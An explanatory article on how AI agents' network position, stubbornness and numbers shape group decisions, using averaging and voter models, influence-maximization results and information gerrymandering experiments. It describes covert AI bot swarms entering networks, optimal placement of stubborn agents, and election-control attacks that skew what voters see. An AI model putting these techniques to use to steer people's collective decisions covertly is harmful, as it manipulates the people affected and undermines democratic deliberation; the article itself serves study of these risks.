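# How network position gives AI agents influence over collective human decisions

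## What network position is and which AI systems occupy it

When people make a decision together, each of them usually hears from only some of the others, while a few members reach almost everyone. A member's network position is their place in this pattern of who hears from whom. AI agents are programs that can read a discussion, write into it and sometimes vote. They now hold network positions in work meetings, on social platforms and on the board of at least one state fund. An agent's influence on a group's decision depends partly on its position.

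Suppose a residents' association has ten members and can afford either a new roof or a lift. Nine of the members are people whose flats form a ring around a courtyard, and each discusses the choice only with the neighbours on either side. The tenth is an AI agent, which posts its opinion in a group chat that all nine residents read and nobody else writes in. The agent has only one of the ten votes, but it supplies a third of the opinions each resident hears, because each hears from two neighbours and the agent.

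### Links, hubs and paths

A diagram of this arrangement is called an influence network. In *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*, Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019) used the term for a directed graph that determines whose voting intentions each member of a group can observe. A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, and here each node is a member. The graph is directed because observation can be one-sided. For example, a resident reads the agent's post, but the agent may read nothing in return. Links here run from the member who speaks to the member who hears. Some papers draw them the other way, which matters when comparing formulas.

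A member's degree is the number of its links. In a directed network, outgoing and incoming links are counted separately, because outgoing links measure a member's audience and incoming links measure its sources. A hub is a member with far more links than most others. The agent has nine outgoing links and each resident has two, so the agent is the association's hub.

Freeman (1978), in *Centrality in Social Networks*, also used betweenness, which counts how often a member lies on the shortest paths between pairs of others. If a pair has several equally short paths, a member is credited with the fraction that run through it. Unlike degree, betweenness reflects what passes through a member on its way to somebody else. In a star of five people, where four talk only to the one in the middle, the middle person lies on the shortest path for each of the six pairs of others. That person can withhold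 or distort the information the others exchange. Freeman therefore read degree as a sign of potential activity and betweenness as a sign of potential control.

The association shows how far degree and betweenness can diverge. If the agent also reads what each resident thinks, all links run both ways. The nine residents form 36 pairs. Nine of these pairs are next-door neighbours and need no go-between. Another nine pairs live two doors apart and have two equally short routes, one through the resident between them and one through the agent, so each pair adds 0.5 to the agent's betweenness. For the remaining 18 pairs, the only shortest route runs through the agent, and each adds 1. The agent's betweenness is 22.5, out of a possible 36 in a network of ten, while each resident's is 0.5. The agent has three times a resident's degree but 45 times a resident's betweenness.

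If the agent posts without reading anybody, it keeps its audience of nine, but its betweenness drops to zero because no path leads into it and so none can pass through it. Freeman's measure assumes two-way links; *Betweenness centrality measures for directed graphs* (White and Borgatti, 1994) extends it to one-way links. Any agent that broadcasts can push its own opinion, and one that also relays what the residents think can change what they believe about one another.

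Even two members with the same degree and the same betweenness can differ in effect, depending on whom their links reach. Suppose the agent and two residents want the lift and the other seven residents want the roof. If the two residents who want the lift live well apart, each has two neighbours who favour the roof. All four of those neighbours see two opinions out of three for the lift, although only three members in ten want it. If the two live next door to each other, each has one link to somebody who already agrees, and only two roof supporters see a majority for the lift. Network researchers call this mistaken local impression a majority illusion. *On the graph theory of majority illusions* traces its connection to the voting game of Stewart and colleagues, where a party does best by reaching as many persuadable people as possible and using few links on those already convinced.

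### Position, numbers, persuasiveness and persistence

If the association does end up with a lift, the agent's place in the chat is only one possible reason. Even if the agent were outside the chat and had two neighbours like everyone else, the lift company could enrol three more agents as members and gain influence through numbers. Or the single agent could write messages that shift a reader further than a neighbour's remark does, which is persuasiveness per message. It could also repeat the same opinion every evening while the residents gradually move toward one another's views, which is persistence. A member that never changes its stated opinion is called a stubborn agent, though some papers use "zealot" or "committed agent".

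These four sources of influence are easy to confuse because real systems mix them. An operator who runs a thousand accounts has the advantage of numbers, but the accounts may also be stubborn, and some may have become hubs. Persistence here means holding to an opinion, but in everyday use it can also mean being online at all hours. Software can easily do both, but an agent that posts around the clock can still change its mind.

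Experiments usually vary just one of these four factors. The main treatments of Stewart and colleagues isolate position by changing the arrangement of links while keeping party sizes and everyone's number of links fixed. The same team also strategically places bots that always declare for their own party, which combines position with persistence. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studies numbers by varying the proportion of language-model agents (programs built on AI that generates text) in groups where people and agents communicate in pairs over 40 rounds. A finding about numbers cannot substitute for one about position. It may not even apply to a group with a different network structure, since structure itself alters how such mixed groups behave, as *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) points out.

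### Which agents sit where, and who put them there

A covert social bot is a software-run account that passes for a person on a social platform. It starts with no audience and gains one as users follow it and the platform's ranking system shows its posts to strangers. Its operator can choose a target, but the bot's position in the network depends on those users and the ranking system. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect language models to make it easier to gain a position. They describe swarms of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate while varying their tone, adapt to responses, work across platforms and need little human oversight. Such a swarm could map a social network and decide where to enter it. Schroeder and colleagues note that agents might work from the periphery rather than the centre,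 since early mobilisation often begins there.

Much of that is projection. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes swarms from ordinary botnets and from synthetic personas that human operators still largely direct. It finds that the components of swarms are already emerging, but that there is no proof yet that fully autonomous swarms are widely used. This suggests that people still mostly choose where to place covert accounts. Whoever chooses, the other members of the group do not know that a machine occupies that position. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), a review of network research on groups of people and AI, calls this a structural hazard because a small fraction of well-placed agents can move a whole group.

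A disclosed assistant gets its audience by invitation. Facilitator, an agent for Teams video meetings, is a current example. As Microsoft describes it, a meeting's organiser or a presenter turns it on, after which it can answer questions in the chat, track the agenda, run a timer and prompt the participants to set goals if they have none. Everyone in the meeting except external participants sees its output, so one person can make it a hub for the group. How often an assistant speaks depends on its maker's decisions as well as the organiser's. OpenAI ran a pilot in which several people shared one conversation with ChatGPT, and its *Group chats in ChatGPT* explains that the company had taught the model to follow the conversation and decide when to respond and when to stay quiet. OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* gives 9 July 2026 as the start of the pilot's wind-down.

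Facilitator also writes notes and summarises the key decisions and open questions, which puts it in a different position, that of summariser. A summariser reads what every member says and every member reads the summary, so it has high betweenness as well as high degree, like the agent that collected the residents' opinions. Participants who missed part of the meeting may know that part only through the notes, though any participant can correct them. A mediator also proposes wording that the members might all accept. Institutions and organisers normally choose who fills these roles, and the members may have little say. Hemmatian and colleagues predict that an AI linking groups that otherwise have no contact will spread information faster but also distort it and make the groups more alike, because it compresses and translates whatever it carries. They treat separately an AI that decides who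 connects to whom or who sees what. Such a system need not be a member of the group, but it sets the position of everyone who is, and they expect it to shift the group more than any single member could.

Some AI systems hold votes. SKAI, which runs on a Kazakh language model, joined the board of Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's state-owned investment fund, on 26 September 2025. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* page lists it as one of eight members, with the prime minister as chair. The government put SKAI on the board, which it elects as the fund's only shareholder. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) announced SKAI as an independent member with voting rights, but the board page does not count it among the four independent directors, and it runs on a supercomputer owned by one of the fund's portfolio companies. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025*, SKAI has taken part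 in six board meetings and analyses regulations and board decisions going back to 2008 to inform the board's choices. SKAI has only one of the eight votes, but its analysis may reach all seven other members.

Unlike SKAI, which votes in its own right, a delegate in the stricter sense votes on behalf of other people, and its position depends on how many of them give it their votes. *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* imagines voters who train an AI on their preferences and consult it about Californian ballot initiatives, shareholder votes or the proposals of a DAO, an online organisation whose members typically vote with digital tokens. The agent in *DAO-AI* (2025) goes beyond advice. It reads a DAO proposal, looks up past deliberation and decides how to vote by itself, so far in a simulation that draws on more than 3,000 real proposals. If many voters individually chose the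 same system as their delegate, one model would guide or cast a large block of votes without anyone having decided that it should.

The hardest position to see is that of an AI that advises a group member from outside the group. A person may direct a team of agents that gather material, argue over it and return a recommendation. In the influence network, the team is linked only to that person, who chose it or whose employer did, and the rest of the group sees only the person. But if that person is a hub or casts many votes, the advice reaches as far as their influence does. JPMorgan's asset-management unit, for example, has to vote shares in thousands of companies. Cooley's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the unit's AI platform, Proxy IQ, analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to the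 portfolio managers. The essay on AI delegates describes Proxy IQ as voting $7 trillion in client assets, but the report describes it as an adviser to the people who vote, in which case its influence depends on how often they follow its recommendations.

### When influence is disproportionate

An agent's influence is disproportionate when it exceeds the agent's share of the members or of the votes. Stewart and colleagues apply the same standard to parties, calling a decision process unbiased if a party's expected share of the vote equals its share of the membership. For a single agent, we can compare its share of the members with its influence weight, which is the share of the group's final opinion that traces back to the agent's starting opinion. In the residents' association, a proportionate weight is 0.1, so an agent with a weight of 0.3 would have three times its share. If the group decides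 by formal vote, we instead compare the agent's share of the votes with its voting power, the probability that its vote decides the result.

Whether influence is disproportionate can depend on what one counts. A facilitator has no vote, so any effect it has on a decision is disproportionate to its share of the votes. It is fairer to compare its influence with its share of the participants. With covert accounts, counting each account separately can hide disproportionate influence. If a thousand bots among a hundred thousand users each have no more influence than an ordinary user, together they have one per cent of the influence, which matches their share of the accounts. But the one person who runs them has the influence of a thousand users. Numbers can therefore give an operator disproportionate influence even when every account looks normal, whereas network position gives it to an individual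 account or agent.

Disproportionate influence is not a fault in itself. Groups give more weight to a member who knows more, and they are often right to. Hemmatian and colleagues argue that a few well-placed AI agents can help people coordinate and search for solutions. They also argue that an AI hub should bring a group to agreement sooner, because it handles more messages than a person and does so faster. They expect this speed to help with easy problems but hurt with hard ones, where the group may settle before it has looked at enough alternatives. A human hub would be slower but could answer for the outcome and might notice that something was wrong. They offer this comparison between the two hubs as a conjecture for experiments to test. In the residents' association, if the agent is the only member to have read the surveyor's report, the residents gain when its opinion counts for more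 than a tenth. But if it has misread the report, all nine residents receive the same mistake and may not discover it by talking to each other.

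## How repeated averaging and imitation turn links into influence

How far a mistake like the agent's spreads depends on what the residents do after reading it. They may shift partway toward what they hear, or they may adopt someone else's opinion entirely. Each habit has a standard mathematical model. Both models start with an influence network and a set of opinions, then apply one simple rule repeatedly to show where the group ends up. Because they leave out argument and evidence, they don't describe a real meeting well, but they are good for isolating the effect of network position.

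### Averaging

The statistician Morris DeGroot published the averaging model in 1974. Each member holds an opinion in the form of a number, say 0 for a resident who firmly wants the roof, 1 for one who firmly wants the lift and 0.5 for one who is torn. In every round, all members replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they can observe, usually including their own:

x(t+1) = W x(t)

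Here x(t) lists everyone's opinion after t rounds, and W is a square table of weights that stay the same in every round. Row i of W shows how member i divides its attention, so each row adds up to 1.

In the earlier five-member star, the middle member is the hub and the other four are leaves. Each member averages its own opinion equally with those of its neighbours, so the hub gives each of the five opinions a weight of 1/5, while a leaf gives 1/2 to its own opinion and 1/2 to the hub's. Suppose the hub starts at 1 and the leaves start at 0. In the first round, the hub drops to 0.2 and every leaf rises to 0.5. In the second, the hub moves to (0.2 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 0.44 and the leaves to (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35. In the third, the hub moves to 0.368 and the leaves to 0.395. The distance between hub and leaves shrinks by 70% each round, and all five soon agree on 0.385.

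That number is the hub's influence weight, because the hub supplied the only opinion other than zero. It is possible to find the weights without running the rounds. They are the numbers s that add up to 1 and satisfy s = sW, which mathematicians call the left eigenvector of W for the eigenvalue 1. In words, a member's weight is the sum of what its listeners pass on to it: each listener contributes its own weight multiplied by the share of attention it gives to that member. Attention from an influential member therefore counts for more. With h for the hub's weight and l for a leaf's, the star gives

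h = h/5 + 4 × l/2

l = h/5 + l/2

The second equation reduces to l = 2h/5. Substituting this into h + 4l = 1 gives 13h/5 = 1, so the hub's weight is 5/13, or 38%, and each leaf's is 2/13, or 15%. If all five had equal weight, each would have 20%.

If all links run both ways and everybody splits attention equally, a member's weight is simply its degree divided by the sum of all degrees. Degree here includes each member's link to itself, so the hub has 5 and the leaves have 2 each, 13 in total. The same formula works for the residents' association, provided the agent reads the residents and revises its opinion as they do. The agent then averages ten opinions and each resident four, so the agent's weight is 10/46, or 22%, against 9% for a resident. The agent's weight is a little over twice its share of the membership. Its betweenness was 45 times a resident's, but its weight is only 2.5 times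 a resident's, so betweenness is a bad guide to influence under plain averaging.

If the members of the star gave no weight to their own opinions, they would never agree, because the hub, starting at 1, and the leaves, starting at 0, would swap opinions in every round. Averaging leads to agreement when every member can reach every other through some chain of links and the network's structure doesn't make opinions cycle in this way.

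### When agreement is also accurate

Suppose the residents are estimating a quantity that has a true value, such as the cost of the lift. Each resident's first guess is right on average, with an error independent of the others'. Golub and Jackson (2010) proved in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* that the consensus of such a group approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the largest influence weight shrinks toward zero. Many small errors cancel out when averaged, but if one error keeps a fixed share of the total, adding more residents doesn't remove it.

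A growing star fails this test. With n leaves, the hub's weight is (n + 1)/(3n + 1), which is 38% for four leaves and 34% for a hundred, and never falls below a third. Even if a thousand leaves had excellent information between them, the group's final estimate would still include about a third of the hub's error. In a plain ring, everyone has the same weight, and a large enough group gets the answer right. This is no longer true when the agent is added to the ring of residents, because its weight levels off at a fifth as the number of flats grows.

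Golub and Jackson also showed that a small group can spoil the consensus, just as a single hub can. This happens if the group stays small while the society grows and everybody outside it keeps giving it at least some minimum share of attention, directly or through others. To sketch the argument, suppose the truth is 0 and the small group believes 1 while everybody else is right. After one round, everyone outside the group is wrong by at least that minimum share. Only the group could then correct them, but if it had enough influence to correct them fully, it also had enough to mislead them in the first place, so it can undo at most part of the error. A handful of AI assistants that a whole organisation consults would fit this description, even if different departments preferred different assistants.

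The theorem depends heavily on errors being independent. If a thousand members each consult a private copy of the same model, no copy has much influence weight, but the copies may all make the same mistake, and averaging does not reduce an error that everyone shares.

Influence also depends on who has an opinion to begin with. DeGroot's rule assumes that everybody does, but on many questions most people have none until they hear one. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) extends the rule to this case. The weight of an opinion then depends on how many members it reaches before any rival opinion does, with well-connected members counting for more. Members of a network who would reach the truth under the ordinary rule may now miss it, because the outcome can reflect only a fraction of what they knew. An agent that posts in the group chat before the residents have thought about the lift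 would gain influence from being early as well as from being central.

### An agent that never moves

Suppose now that one member of the star is a stubborn agent that keeps its opinion at 1, while the other four start at 0 and average as before. All four end at 1, wherever the agent sits. Repeated averaging keeps moving them toward the agent's opinion, directly or through the hub, and no other member holds a fixed opinion that would move them back. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) establishes more generally that a lone stubborn agent, or several that share an opinion, will eventually bring everyone they can reach to that opinion.

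In DeGroot's model, then, position has no effect on where a group with one stubborn agent ends up. It sets the speed. If the agent is the hub, each leaf moves halfway to 1 in every round, reaching 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. If the agent is a leaf, its opinion has to pass through the hub, which also hears three other leaves still close to 0. Writing h for the hub's opinion and l for that of the three ordinary leaves, each round gives

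new h = (h + 1 + 3l)/5

new l = (l + h)/2

When the agent is at a leaf, the hub's opinion moves to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.308 in the first three rounds, and the other leaves' opinions move to 0, 0.1 and 0.17. After the first few rounds, the remaining gap between their opinions and the agent's shrinks by 8.2% per round, so it halves about every eight rounds. The agent needs 55 rounds to bring the others' average opinion within 0.01 of its own from a leaf, and seven from the hub.

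Real groups have deadlines. If this group votes after five rounds, the other four members are at 0.97 when the agent is the hub and at an average of 0.33 when it is a leaf. In a yes-or-no vote, the agent would win as the hub and lose as a leaf, although in theory it would eventually win from either position.

The prediction that one immovable member always captures everybody is hard to believe, and the usual repair is to let people hold on to part of what they originally thought. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, modelled each new opinion as a mixture of two things, the weighted average of the opinions around a member and the considerations that shaped the member's opinion at the start. DeGroot's model is the limiting case in which the second part fades to nothing. With a weight of 0.2 on starting opinions, the rule becomes

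x(t+1) = 0.8 W x(t) + 0.2 x(0)

If the stubborn agent is the hub, each leaf's opinion l stops changing when l = 0.8 × (l + 1)/2 + 0.2 × 0. This simplifies to 0.6l = 0.4, so l ≈ 0.67.

If the agent is a leaf, each ordinary leaf settles at l = 0.8 × (l + h)/2, which makes l two thirds of h. The hub settles at h = 0.8 × (h + 1 + 3l)/5. Substituting 2h/3 for l gives h = 0.16h + 0.16 + 0.32h, so h = 0.16/0.52 = 0.31 and l = 0.21. The four others average (0.31 + 3 × 0.21)/4, or 0.23.

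Position now affects the destination as well as the speed, and it does so even when people are only slightly attached to their first opinions:

| Weight on own starting opinion | Mean of the four others, agent at the hub | Mean of the four others, agent at a leaf |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.06 |

As people become more resistant to changing their opinions, the agent loses influence at every position in the network, but it loses far more at the outer edge. An opinion that starts there has to pass through more people, and each person's resistance weakens it.

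*Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays* (Singh, Moharir and Saharsrabudhe, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion through a different mechanism. Members in its model remember only a limited and sometimes delayed selection of what others said, and they have a constant tendency of their own that keeps a bot from taking over completely. When members behave alike, a single bot pulls everybody toward an opinion exactly when its own leaning exceeds the level at which the group would have settled without it. The shape of the network doesn't change this condition, but it does affect how far the bot pulls them. The paper works this out for a hub with spokes by comparing a bot that reaches only the hub with one that reaches everybody.

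### Copying a neighbour

Many decisions don't allow an intermediate opinion such as 0.67. For example, a resident may have to vote for either the roof or the lift. In the voter model, which *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* (2018) traces to two papers from 1973 and 1975, every opinion is either 0 or 1. At each step, a randomly chosen member copies the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. A member with ten neighbours therefore has a one in ten chance of copying the only dissenter among them, whereas a member who followed the majority would never do so.

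Without stubborn agents, a finite group that copies in this way ends up unanimous, and the probability that it agrees on 1 is the sum of the DeGroot influence weights of the agents that start at 1. If each member of the star copies a random choice from itself and its neighbours, the group agrees on 1 with probability 5/13 when only the hub starts at 1, and 2/13 when only one leaf does.

When some stubborn agents hold opinion 0 and others hold opinion 1, unanimity is impossible and the free members keep changing their minds. Each free member copied its present opinion from a neighbour, who had copied it from one of its own neighbours, and so on. Traced backward, these copies form a random walk through the network, which stops at the first stubborn agent it meets because stubborn agents copy nobody. In the long run, therefore, the free members' starting opinions have no effect, and a member's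 chance of holding opinion 1 is the chance that a random walk starting from that member meets a stubborn agent with opinion 1 before it meets one with opinion 0.

The same walk solves the averaging model with several stubborn agents, except that the chance becomes the opinion at which a member settles. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* extends the method to partly stubborn members by giving each one an imaginary stubborn twin that holds the member's starting opinion. From a leaf next to a stubborn hub, each step of the walk goes to the hub with probability 0.4, goes to the twin with probability 0.2, and stays at the leaf with probability 0.4. The walk therefore reaches the hub before the twin two times out of three, which accounts for the 0.67 in the table.

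In a fully mixed group, where anyone may copy anyone, the walk is equally likely to end at any of the stubborn agents. If z1 of them hold opinion 1 and z0 hold opinion 0, each free member holds opinion 1 with probability z1/(z1 + z0). This probability does not depend on the number of free members. If two stubborn agents hold opinion 1 and one holds opinion 0, on average two thirds of the group will hold opinion 1, whether it has ten free members or ten million.

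The average split does not show how much the split varies. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2025) derives the full distribution for a fully mixed group. With one stubborn agent on each side, every split of the free members is equally likely, from unanimity for 0 to unanimity for 1. As the number of stubborn agents grows, the split stays closer to its average. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) finds that the width of the distribution falls with the square root of the number of stubborn agents and does not depend on their share of the population. It finds the same pattern in fully mixed groups, rings and square grids. Fifty stubborn agents on each side keep a very large group within about five percentage points of an even split most of the time, though in a city of a million those hundred agents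 would be only one in ten thousand of the population.

An operator whose stubborn agents outnumber the other side's is more likely to win a vote when both sides grow in proportion, even though average support stays the same. The distribution that Braha and de Aguiar derived implies that with two stubborn agents for the lift and one for the roof, a large group has a majority for the lift 75% of the time. With twenty against ten, this rises to 97%. Braha and de Aguiar present this amplification as good news because they assume that most of the stubborn voters are right, but the effect is the same if most of them are wrong.

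All of this holds for groups without structure. In a star network, if the hub is stubborn for opinion 1 and one leaf is stubborn for opinion 0, every other leaf ends up with opinion 1. A walk from any of those leaves must reach the hub before it can reach the stubborn leaf, so the stubborn leaf has no influence on them.

The residents' association lies between these extremes. Suppose that the agent steadily posts for the lift, one resident holds out for the roof, and each of the other eight copies at random from their two neighbours and the agent. The holdout's next-door neighbours then want the roof 13/34 of the time, or 38%. For residents two, three and four doors away, the figures are 15%, 6% and 3%. One stubborn member on each side would split a fully mixed group evenly over time, but here position alone raises the agent's average share of the other eight to 85%.

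The distance between opposing stubborn agents also matters. When Mobilia and colleagues put two opposing zealots side by side on a grid, their effects largely cancelled out, and the rest of the population drifted close to unanimity on one side or the other. When the zealots were as far apart as possible, the population stayed much more mixed. In *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010) modelled people who meet at random and average opinions instead of copying them, and found that opposing stubborn agents can produce lasting disagreement and opinions that never stop fluctuating.

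### Choosing the best positions

In 2013, Yildiz and colleagues studied where to place stubborn agents in the voter model to give them the most influence on long-run expected opinions, according to *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (2019).

The best position depends on where the opponent already is. Suppose ten members stand in a row, each copying only from the members on either side, and a stubborn opponent holds third place. A stubborn newcomer does best in fourth place. The opponent's opinion can reach the six members beyond only by passing through the newcomer, so the newcomer wins all six. At the far end of the row, it would win on average only three of the six members between it and the opponent. Fourth place has no more links than the places next to it, but it is valuable because it cuts the opponent off from the rest of the row.

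Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, posed the general problem of choosing k people in a network so that adoption spreads from them as widely as possible. They had marketing in mind, where the chosen people might receive a free sample. They studied two models of spread. In one, people adopt once the combined weight of adopters among their contacts passes a personal threshold. In the other, each new adopter gets a single chance to convert each contact. The basic versions of both models assume that people never reverse an adoption, which fits purchases better than opinions.

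Finding the best k people is NP-hard, which means that no known method reliably solves large cases exactly in reasonable time. But a greedy method always achieves at least 63% of the best possible expected spread. At each step, it picks the person who adds most to the expected spread, given those already chosen. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a person never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set contained in it. At any step, adding everyone in the best set of k people would close the gap between the current spread and the best possible one. At least one of them would therefore close at least 1/k of that gap alone, and the greedy choice closes at least as much. After k choices, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k, or less than 37%, of the best possible spread.

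Kempe and colleagues tested the method on a co-authorship network of 10,748 physicists. In the threshold version, it outperformed choosing the people with the highest degree by about 18%, and choosing those with the shortest average distance to everyone else by more than 40%. The hubs tended to cluster, so targeting several of them reached many of the same people. If one account has 100 readers and a second account's 90 readers are all among them, pairing the first with a third account that has 30 different readers reaches more people. In one simulation where adoption spread easily, choosing the first person well led almost a quarter of the network to adopt, and adding more hubs had almost no effect. When more than twelve people were chosen, even random choice did better than choosing by degree.

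Persuading a hub can give an agent much less of an advantage than being one. Suppose an outside agent whose opinion stays fixed at 1 can talk to only one member of the star, who gives it the same weight as any other contact. All five members start at 0 and put a weight of 0.2 on that starting opinion. Their mean opinion settles at 0.19 if the agent talks to the hub and 0.16 if it talks to a leaf. Occupying the hub gave almost three times as much influence as occupying a leaf, but persuading the hub gives only a fifth more than persuading a leaf, because the hub divides its attention among more contacts. With a weight of 0.5 on starting opinions, persuading a leaf moves the mean slightly more, to 0.051 compared with 0.048 through the hub.

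*Zealotry and Influence Maximization in the Voter Model* (Romero Moreno, Manino and colleagues, 2020) found a similar reversal on larger networks. In its model, an outside campaigner divided a budget among the members, some of whom were biased against the campaigner's opinion. With a large budget or mild bias, the best plan put more into hubs. With a small budget or strong bias, it favoured unbiased members, and those with few links tended to get more than those with many. A covert operator with a handful of accounts is closer to the second case. This gives some theoretical support to Schroeder and colleagues' suggestion that AI swarms might work from the periphery, though their reason was different.

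Wilder and Vorobeychik (2017) moved the problem from marketing to voting in *Controlling Elections through Social Influence*. In their model, an attacker plants a message that spreads from contact to contact and moves one candidate up a place in the ranking of every voter it reaches. In a two-candidate race, each rival supporter who receives the message changes the margin by two votes. To maximize the expected margin, the attacker can use the greedy method, with the same 63% guarantee.

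Maximising the chance of winning is harder. If the candidate needs fifty more votes, the first forty-nine don't change the result, so there are no diminishing returns to exploit. Wilder and Vorobeychik proved that guaranteeing any fixed fraction of the best possible chance, however small, is NP-hard.

This computational difficulty applies to the worst possible networks. On four real networks, with between 1,224 and 2,888 members, Wilder and Vorobeychik compared their quick method for changing the margin with a far slower exact search. The quick method achieved at least 73% of the best possible change in every setting, and almost 100% with two candidates, so computational difficulty is not much of a defence. The attacker's ignorance may be a better one, since an attacker using the method needs to know who is linked to whom, how readily messages pass between them and whom each voter prefers.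 Wilder and Vorobeychik assumed the attacker knew all of this and generated the preferences at random.

### What the models assume about people

Both rules assume that members never ask where an opinion came from. If three neighbours all repeat what the agent posted, a member counts it three times. Experiments give this assumption some support. Golub and Jackson cite work by Choi, Gale and Kariv in which people in networks of three drew sensible conclusions in some circumstances but did less well with repeated observations and with indirect information of uncertain origin. Later experiments have tended to find that averaging describes how people learn from each other better than full Bayesian reasoning does. These results support averaging as an approximation in small, artificial tasks, but they are much weaker evidence about a residents' meeting that lasts all evening.

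There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. When Friedkin and Johnsen published their model, they knew of no research programme that had tested its implications. Mobilia and colleagues compared the voter model with American presidential elections from 1876 to 2004, in which winners took between 48% and 61% of the vote, excluding contests with strong third candidates. Vote shares in a simulated population with some zealots vary over a similar range. Mobilia and colleagues called the similarity qualitative, and it is weak evidence because many other processes also produce close elections. The study of physicists used a real network but assigned the strength of influence along each link rather than measuring it.

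The rules also assume that a second neighbour with the same opinion adds exactly as much influence as the first. People may instead hold out until several of their contacts agree. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, describes versions of the voter model in which influence is not proportional to the number of agreeing neighbours. In one of them, a group with few zealots spends most of its time near one of two lopsided splits of opinion, and it gathers around a single split only when zealotry exceeds a critical level. Smooth formulas such as z1/(z1 + z0) don't predict how such a group behaves.

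People's openness to others' opinions also changes. *Optimizing Opinions with Stubborn Agents* argues for models in which members become less open over time. Like the deadline in the star network, this would turn the hub's speed advantage into a lasting one.

For AI agents, the most important assumption is probably that the weights are fixed. The leaves of the star always give a stubborn hub half of their attention, even if they notice that it never changes its opinion or know that it is a machine. If they gave it a tenth and kept the weight of 0.2 on their starting opinions, they would settle at 0.29 instead of 0.67. That is only slightly more than the 0.23 the same agent achieves from a leaf when everybody trusts it as much as they trust each other.

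## Information gerrymandering: skewing what each voter sees

In the averaging and copying models, a hub or a stubborn agent can sway a group's decision. Stewart and colleagues found that even without either, and with equal parties and equal numbers of links, one party could win more than its share of the votes purely because of who saw whom. They called this information gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts so that a party wins a larger share of seats than of votes.

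### The voter game

In March 2018, Stewart and colleagues recruited 2,520 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Only those who correctly answered four questions about the rules could play. Each game had 24 players, including any bots, split into a yellow party and a purple party of twelve each. For 240 seconds, players could declare and change their voting intentions while watching a poll that showed the current intentions of six players. They knew the poll covered only part of the group. Their intention when time ran out became their vote.

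A party won if it got more than 60% of the final vote, which takes 15 votes out of 24. Each member of the winning party earned $2, and each member of the losing party earned $0.50. If neither party won, the game ended in deadlock and nobody earned anything. A purple player therefore wants purple to win, but if yellow is a few votes short of winning, switching to yellow can earn them $0.50 instead of nothing.

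To predict what players would do, the researchers built a model with six parameters. A player's chance of declaring for their own party depends on what the poll projects (a win for their party, a win for the other party or deadlock) and on whether the game is in its early or late phase. They estimated these chances from games with balanced polls, then used them to predict the results with skewed ones. Bara, Lev and Turrini (2022), in *Predicting Voting Outcomes in the Presence of Communities*, reused the model and give the average values, with the late phase starting after 83 seconds:

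| Poll projects | Chance of backing own party, early | Chance of backing own party, late |
|---|---|---|
| Own party wins | 97.5% | 97.9% |
| Deadlock | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Other party wins | 59.8% | 57.4% |

These are averages over very different people, some of whom behaved like stubborn agents and never switched. On average, players mostly ignored a projected deadlock but were much more likely to defect when the poll projected defeat. In a poll of six, three opponents meant a projected deadlock and four meant a projected defeat. Late in the game, the fourth opponent raised a player's chance of defecting from 9% to 43%, and a fifth or sixth did not raise it further.

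### Influence assortment and the influence gap

The measure that Stewart and colleagues devised follows from this. Write Δ for the proportion of players in someone's poll who belong to that person's own party. The person's influence assortment is

a = Δ, if Δ is at least 1/2

a = −(1 − Δ), if Δ is less than 1/2

Assortment is positive for people who mostly see their own side and negative for people who mostly see the other, with a jump between the two when about half of what a person sees comes from their own side. A party's influence gap is the average assortment of its human members minus the average for the other party's human members. The averages exclude bots because bots ignore polls.

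The printed formula gives 0.5 to anyone whose poll is evenly split. In the baseline condition everyone's poll had three players from each party, so the average assortment should be 0.5, but the paper reports zero. A caption in the paper describes an evenly split poll as "no influence assortment", so the researchers probably scored ties as zero. Bara and colleagues use the printed formula and score them 0.5. When ties are equally common in both parties, as in the baseline, the choice of score doesn't affect the gap between the parties. If every member of one party saw a tie and nobody in the other did, the two methods would give gaps that differ by 0.5.

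A group of twelve is enough to show the effect. Each party has six members, and every member sees five others and is visible to five others:

| Members | What each sees | Δ | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six yellows | 3 yellow, 2 purple | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Four purples | 3 yellow, 2 purple | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Two purples | 5 purple | 1 | 1 |

Ten of the twelve voters see a yellow majority, although the parties are equal in size. Yellow's average assortment is 0.6. Purple's average is (4 × −0.6 + 2 × 1)/6, or −0.07, so yellow has an influence gap of 0.67.

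Each party has 30 outgoing links, and purple wastes most of its share. Twenty go to ten members who see only two purples each, one short of a majority. The other ten go to two purples who see only other purples. Three links each would have given those two a purple majority, so four of the ten are surplus. In total, 24 of purple's 30 links don't help put it ahead in anyone's poll. Yellow wastes none, because it appears exactly three times in each of ten polls. People who gerrymander electoral districts waste an opponent's votes in the same way, by spreading some of the opponent's voters thinly and packing the rest into a few districts.

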